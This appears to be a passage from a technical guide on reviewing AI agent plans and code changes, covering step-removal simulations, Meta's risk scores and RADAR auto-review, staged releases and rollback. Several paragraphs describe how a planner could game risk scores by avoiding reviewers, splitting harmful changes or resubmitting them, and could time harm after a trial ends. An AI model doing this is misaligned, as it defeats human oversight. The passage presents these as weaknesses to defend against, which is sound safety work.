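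A second check can reduce the number of alarms to review. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 5 of the 7 harmful steps and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. About one alarm in six would then be real, but the two checks together would miss half the harmful steps. Two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, in which case the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

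### Removing and varying each step

Another way to test a plan, suggested by contingency analysis, is to simulate the whole plan, then repeat the simulation with one step missing or slightly different. If a small change to a step makes a forbidden outcome appear or disappear, that step needs close attention however short it is.

Take the ten-step database migration from earlier. Suppose the conversion program contains a mistake that damages 3,000 of the 200,000 records, or 1.5%. The comparison allows up to 2% of records to differ, so it passes and the agent deletes the originals. A simulation that includes the mistake would give these results:

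| Version of the plan | Lines in the step | Records lost permanently | People emailed without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | – | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Step 1: give access to only two databases | 1 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Step 4: record blank preferences as "may not email" | 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Step 6: require every record to match | 1 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Step 7: leave out the renaming | 3,500 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
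| Step 10: leave out the deletion | 3 | 0 | 30,000 |

The test identifies steps 4, 6 and 10, which total five lines, and shows that the 3,500-line renaming affects neither outcome. The earlier check for lost abilities missed steps 4 and 6.

If removing an action changes the outcome, the plan depends on that action, but the action isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, removing the conversion program would change almost everything, because the migration can't work without it. The reviewer therefore has to look at the forbidden outcomes, not at how much changes overall.

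The test can also miss dangerous steps. Step 1 appears harmless because nothing in this simulation used the extra permissions. If the reviewer also puts the wrong database name in step 10, an agent with broad access deletes another database, while one with limited access gets an error message. Steps that set permissions or limits need testing together with a mistake in a later step.

A reviewer who removes one step at a time can also miss duplicate causes. If two steps each copy a customer file to a public folder, removing either one leaves the file public, so neither seems to matter. The reviewer can find the problem by removing both steps. Another way is to start with an empty plan and add one step at a time, so that the problem shows up as soon as the first copy step is added.

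The reviewer also has to decide whether to let the planner respond to a change. Keeping the later steps fixed shows what the original plan depends on. Letting the planner revise them shows whether it would reach the same outcome another way, which is useful if the reviewer is considering blocking only one step.

### What the test costs

For a plan with k steps, testing the removal of each step and v variations of it requires

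number of runs = 1 + k × (1 + v)

Testing a ten-step plan with three variations of each step would take 41 runs. If the results vary by chance and the reviewer repeats each version 20 times, the total is 820 runs. Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks averaged 135,000 tokens a run without forecasts, and at that rate the 820 runs would use about 110 million tokens. A 1,000-step plan tested the same way would need about 80,000 runs.

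Rare outcomes take many more runs to observe. An outcome with a 1% chance of occurring in each run needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Removing steps in groups can take far fewer tests than removing them one at a time. If a single step causes the harm, a reviewer can remove half the steps, see whether the harm disappears, and repeat the process on the half that contains the harmful step. This would find one step among 1,000 in about ten rounds. It works only if the plan still runs without the removed steps, and often it doesn't.

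### When the simulator lacks the part that matters

On 8 January 2021, Europe's main power grid split in two, partly because a component was missing from a grid model. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) traces the split to a substation at Ernestinovo in Croatia. A device called a coupler joined two busbars there (conductors to which a substation's lines connect). The Croatian grid operator had modelled the busbars as a single point, which left out the coupler.

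Alarms about the coupler's high load began in the two hours before the split. The control-room staff judged the situation stable, mainly because their simulations forecast no further overload. The flow was still close to the forecast at 13:30 but exceeded it after 14:00. At 14:04 the coupler's protection disconnected it, and overloaded transformers and a line in Serbia disconnected next. More lines across south-eastern Europe then disconnected within about 20 seconds. Automatic measures prevented any major loss of supply, and operators rejoined the two parts of the grid after about an hour.

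The staff could forecast the current through the coupler and analyse the substation by hand, but the automatic analysis could not calculate what would happen if the coupler disconnected, because its model did not contain the coupler. Running the analysis more often would not have helped. According to the expert panel, testing for the coupler's disconnection would have revealed the danger earlier. The panel recommended that operators model such couplers and test their loss.

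A simulator for software plans can have the same kind of gap. If a simulated copy of PocketOS's systems had kept the backups on a separate volume, it would have forecast a short outage from the deletion, and varying the command would not have exposed the error. Reviewers can look for such gaps by asking what the simulator leaves out and by testing whether it reproduces past incidents. A limited trial on the live system may be the only way to find a mechanism that nobody has modelled and that has never caused an incident.

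## Assigning review effort by predicted harm and releasing plans in stages

Nobody has time to run detailed forecasts and live trials for every step of every plan. A reviewer with limited time should spend each minute where it is likely to prevent the most harm:

value per minute = chance of harm × damage if it happens × chance that review prevents it / minutes of review

The table applies this to three steps, using invented numbers.

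| Step | Chance of harm | Damage | Chance that review prevents it | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage volume (3 lines) | 1% | $500,000 | 80% | 20 | $200 |
| Convert customer records (1,800 lines) | 20% | $5,000 | 60% | 120 | $5 |
| Rename report fields (3,500 lines) | 5% | $500 | 50% | 60 | $0.21 |

The deletion comes first in the review even though it is the shortest step and the least likely to go wrong. The hard part is estimating how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Some companies now estimate the likelihood from records of past incidents.

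### Meta's diff risk score

Meta's diff risk score estimates how likely a proposed code change, or diff, is to cause a severe incident, such as an outage. The score is based on how similar changes turned out in the past, whereas a predictive guardrail forecasts what an action will do.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained several models on 855,282 code changes from one part of Meta, including 1,981 that had caused severe incidents. Meta's experts investigate what triggered each incident, so the labels for which changes caused incidents are more reliable than labels made by tracing altered lines. They then tested the models on about 181,000 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents.

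Each model ranked the changes by risk. The table shows the percentage of the 305 that Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of all changes. Meta used the 5% level at weekends, when fewer engineers are available, and the 50% level at peak times such as Black Friday.

| Model | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5 | 10 | 50 |
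| Logistic regression, then in use | 18.7 | 27.9 | 84.6 |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on past incidents | 23.6 | 35.7 | 83.0 |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on past incidents | 26.2 | 42.3 | 88.5 |

The regression used measures of the change, the files and the author's experience. The two Llama language models read the change's title, code and test plan. Before extra training on incidents, both did worse than the regression. After it, the smaller one came out ahead, probably because Meta had also trained it on past code changes. The regression's figures are now out of date, since Meta (2025) says a specially trained Llama model produces the score.

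Even the best model in the test would mostly have held back harmless changes. At the 10% level, it would have stopped about 18,100 changes, of which 129, or one in 140, were harmful. That is still much higher than the average rate of one in 590, so a high score is a good reason to review a change but a poor reason to reject it. A low score doesn't guarantee that a change is safe, since 35 of the harmful changes were in the half that the model ranked safest.

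Size still contributes to these scores, but less than the history of the files does. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each predictor improved the fit of a similar regression. The improvement was 488 for whether a past incident had involved any of the changed files, 91 for whether the code belonged to a core service, 80 for churn and 24 for the number of files. Churn is also a measure of size, though the paper describes it in one place as the number of changed lines and in another as the total length of the changed files.

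Meta used the score to relax its code freezes, periods when it had blocked most changes to avoid outages. In the winter of 2023, it held back only 16% of changes. Developers made 42% more changes to the codebase than in the previous winter, yet severe incidents fell by 52%. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and other things may have changed between the two winters. Kurup and colleagues also propose using their model to relax code freezes at Prime Video.

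### How RADAR approves changes without a person

Meta also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). The company built it because each developer was producing 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, mostly thanks to AI agents, and reviewers could not keep up. A change goes through the following steps:

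1. RADAR checks who or what wrote it. One of Meta's AI tools works from stored instructions, each for a particular kind of edit. Its changes qualify only if that set of instructions has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected the results. Human authors need suitable experience and on-call duties.
2. RADAR excludes sensitive areas, such as open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting law.
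3. It checks the risk score. By default, a person's change must be among the safest 5% of all changes and an AI tool's among the safest 20%. The limit rises to 50% for AI instructions with a strong safety record.
4. A language model reads the change. It approves the change only if every edit fits a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person.
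5. Automatic checks, such as builds and tests, must give acceptable results.
6. An approved AI change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. Daily caps limit how many changes can come from one set of instructions.

Engineers can make an exception for a fixed, non-AI transformation by approving it once, after which its changes skip steps 3 and 4. One part of the company has also effectively switched off the risk-score check for automated changes.

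The language model can approve large but trivial edits that simpler rules might flag, so it avoids some of the unnecessary review that a size threshold causes. It can also catch a logic error in a short edit.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged have one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes and are reverted a third as often.

### Why one fiftieth is not RADAR's effect

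RADAR handles changes already selected as low-risk and leaves the rest to people, so its incident rate would be lower even if its review did nothing. The test by Abreu and colleagues suggests how large this selection effect can be. The half of the changes that the best model ranked safest had about one eighth the incident rate of the other half. The model ranked them after the incidents had happened, so its ranking could not have prevented any. RADAR selects more narrowly, because it also considers the author, the area of code and the type of edit.

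Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is "not a causal estimate". They also report that safety did not suffer when Meta raised a risk-score limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. But readers can't check this claim because the paper gives only one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, without separate rates for before and after the limit was raised.

A footnote gives more direct evidence about the effect of removing people from review. Experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is reassuring, but it is hard to tell afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

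A fairer test would randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and the rest to RADAR, but it would have to be very large because outages are rare. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand. One fiftieth of that is 4 in 100,000. Meta would need about 600,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

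### How risk scores can fail

A model trained on past incidents has no examples of harm that has never happened. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse over time and need retraining. Meta says configuration changes are another large cause of incidents, and it is developing separate models for them. The outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare began with data, settings or permissions, so a score for code alone might not have covered the steps that triggered them. An AI agent's plan can also include payments, emails and commands, for which a company may have no incident records.

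A single score can hide an extreme risk. *CCCE* (2026) describes a system that scores six features of a change from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The system improves on a line count by scoring the number of dependent projects separately from the size of the change. But suppose the six weights are equal. A one-line change that scores 1 for dependent projects, 1 for importance to the business and 0 for everything else would average 0.33, which is lower than the average for a change that scores 0.4 on every feature. A reviewer can avoid this by adding rules that apply whatever the average, such as requiring a person's approval for any deletion of customer data.

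Scores become less reliable when a planner learns to lower them. In the regression by Mockus and colleagues, changes with more reviewers and better-tested code had a higher predicted risk, probably because engineers take more care over dangerous code. A planner rewarded for low scores might learn to avoid reviewers and tests, which would make its changes more dangerous. Mockus and colleagues saw a similar problem with human developers, and say Meta couldn't use a model that seemed to recommend less review or testing.

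Meta's own advice could also encourage this kind of gaming. Liu and colleagues show a warning screen that advises anyone making a long change to make smaller ones. A planner could respond by splitting a harmful change into pieces that each score lower.

Repeated attempts make a harmful change more likely to get through. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, 11.5% of harmful changes fell in the safest half. If a planner submitted 20 versions of a harmful change and each had an independent 11.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 91%. Real versions would resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but a reviewer should still limit resubmissions. RADAR does not verify a human-written change that someone has already rejected.

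Even with human authors, it is hard to tell whether a lower score means less risk. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest code changes. Half got an extra expert reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to proceed without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. In this group, 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Reviewers also wrote more comments, while the time to process a change rose by less than 0.5%. But the researchers note that the score is a model's output, so a lower one may not mean fewer incidents.

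Reviewers can check the harm predictions by fully reviewing a random sample of low-scoring changes. If 3% of those changes had a hidden fault that reviewers could recognise, a sample of 100 would include at least one faulty change about 95% of the time. The sample would probably miss a fault that affected one change in 10,000.

### Releasing a change in stages

Some harmful steps will pass any review, so the way a plan is carried out should limit the damage they can do. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the checks that every code or configuration change at Meta has to pass as it goes live. A typical staged release works like this:

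1. Engineers try the change on a test system that receives a copy of real traffic.
2. They release it to a few machines or one small region.
3. After a set waiting period, software compares measurements such as errors, crashes and memory use with limits or with the same measurements on unchanged machines.
4. If the results are acceptable, the release moves to a larger group. If not, the software usually restores the old version automatically, though some systems pause and call an engineer.

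The comparison with unchanged machines matters because traffic varies during the day. If errors rise in both groups, the change is probably not the cause. The software also checks important related services, since a change may harm a system that its author doesn't know about.

False alarms can undermine these checks because engineers stop investigating alerts. Meta lets engineers test a proposed check on 30 days of past data to see which incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. With this and other improvements, the company cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year.

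Releasing a plan in stages limits the loss even when nobody has foreseen the fault. If a faulty change costs $1 a minute on each server and engineers remove it after 15 minutes, releasing it to 10,000 servers at once costs $150,000, while releasing it to 1% of them first costs $1,500.

The same method can apply to an AI agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends gradually releasing a new version of an agent to more users, and returning to the old version if there are signs of leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use.

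### How many trial uses are enough

Suppose a change harms one use in 1,000. If each use is independent, the chance that a trial of n uses includes at least one harmful case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 3,000 uses, this is about 95%. More generally, a 95% chance of seeing a harm requires about 3 divided by its rate.

| Harm affects one use in | Trial uses for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 300 |
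| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 |

A trial with no harm is only limited evidence that a wider release would be safe. If nothing goes wrong in 3,000 uses, the harm rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, about 10,000 of the next ten million uses would be harmful.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm immediately. A lost record may be obvious, but an extra failed request is not obvious when 1% of requests fail anyway. A reviewer would need about 160,000 requests in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%. KL and colleagues let engineers skip checks on very small groups because the results would mostly reflect chance.

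### Harm that a trial may not show

More trial uses don't help if the harm appears after the trial ends. A memory leak, for example, makes a program use more and more memory until it crashes. Lindon and Kallus (2026) explain in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* that some devices may crash within minutes and others after hours. If every crash took at least two hours, a one-hour trial on a million devices would find nothing. The trial has to last longer than the delay, so someone has to estimate the delay in advance.

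Other harms appear only at full scale. Suppose a company's database can handle 10,000 queries a second and normally receives 6,000. A new version of an app doubles the number of queries each user generates. The load changes as follows:

| Share of users with the new version | Queries per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,060 | Works normally |
| 10% | 6,600 | Works normally |
| 50% | 9,000 | Works normally |
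| 100% | 12,000 | Database overloaded |

Measuring the resources a change uses can reveal a danger long before it does any harm. Here, the number of queries per user doubles even in the 1% trial, so a reviewer who measured it could calculate that the database would fail once about two thirds of users had the new version. A reviewer who checked only whether the app worked would approve the first three stages.

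A test system can't replace a trial on the live system because, according to KL and colleagues, it can't fully match the live system's scale and hardware. The trial also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault, which Google's staged release before its 2025 outage did not. A planner with access to the trial's end date could schedule a harmful action for the following day.

### Limits, delays and a tested way back

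A limit on reach restricts what a step can affect, however small the step looks. An agent's credentials might allow it to delete test volumes but not live ones, or a database might require a second approval for any command that changes more than 100 customer records. The system has to enforce these limits itself so that a wrong forecast or a misleading explanation can do less damage. The limits should also cover totals across commands.

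Irreversible steps need a delay beforehand, during which any harm can become visible. Before deleting a database, a company could cut off all access to it for a month. If a program still needs the data, it will fail while the company can restore access. Keeping the database in normal use during the delay would reveal much less, because nothing would fail until the deletion.

The one-month delay would be too short if some program used the database only once a quarter. Someone also has to watch for problems during the delay and have the authority to cancel the deletion.

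Reviewers should ask for evidence that a rollback, which restores the previous version, has worked in a test. Paraspatki and colleagues report that an author at Meta can clear a high-risk warning by adding a plan for safe rollback. But a plan can fail. Suppose a new version of a shop's software saves 5,000 orders in a format the old version can't read. Restoring the old version would bring back the website but leave those orders inaccessible. The shop could discover this by releasing the new version to a few customers, rolling it back and checking their orders.

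Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that rollback can restore an agent's configuration but can't undo some actions the agent has taken outside the system.

### Stopping conditions written beforehand

People who want a release to succeed can usually find a reason to ignore a bad result. They should therefore write down what would stop it before they see any data. For a new payment program, the conditions might be:

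- Release to 1% of customers for at least 48 hours and 3,000 payments.
- Roll back if anyone is charged twice, or if the failure rate is more than half a percentage point above that of the comparison group.
- Pause if measurements are missing for five minutes.
- Let the payments team, not the planner, change these conditions.

The condition about missing data matters because a fault may also stop the measurements. KL and colleagues count it as a weakness when a check has no rule for missing data.

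Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, that chance is 5% if someone looks once, but about 25% if someone looks 20 times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result. Lindon and Kallus developed a method that accounts for continuous checking, including when harm is delayed. In a real trial that randomly assigned devices to old or new software, it detected an increase in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately.

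Early results can also mislead. Lindon and Kallus simulated a change that made customers buy sooner but spend less. The change looked better at first, but the old version earned more in the end. An early lead is therefore a poor reason to end a trial early, though clear evidence of serious harm justifies stopping it.

Small losses can also add up over many releases. If each update to an agent is allowed to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before, 20 updates could all pass while accuracy falls by 20 points. Lonkar proposes comparing each update's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, and limiting the total loss when that version has to change. The proposal also requires new test data for each update, because an agent may have adapted to the old tests. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

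### Matching the check to the step

The best check depends on whether someone can undo the step, how soon any harm would appear, and whether a forecast is likely to be reliable.

| Can someone undo it? | When would harm appear? | Reliable forecast? | Suitable check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Quickly | Yes | Automatic forecast, then staged release with rollback | Changing a server's memory limit |
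| Yes | Quickly | No | Very small first stage with a comparison group | Changing how a website loads its pages |
| Yes | Slowly | Yes | Forecast for the whole period and a limit on the total | Keeping more log files, which gradually fill a disk |
| Yes | Slowly | No | Long trial, keeping the old version ready | Releasing software that may leak memory |
| No | Quickly | Yes | Forecast, a person's approval and a delay | Deleting an old database after tracing what uses it |
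| No | Quickly | No | Test on a copy, then a few cases where a loss would be acceptable | Sending payments through an unfamiliar bank system |
| No | Slowly | Yes | Long-range forecast and independent approval | Shortening the time a company keeps backups |
| No | Slowly | No | Replace with a reversible step or refuse | Publishing medical records with the names removed |

A reviewer can sometimes change a step so that an easier check is enough. For example, adding a 30-day recovery period makes a deletion reversible, as long as any harm would appear within those 30 days. The PocketOS deletion showed that a planner's claim that data can be recovered is not enough, so the reviewer should treat the deletion as permanent until someone has tested the recovery.
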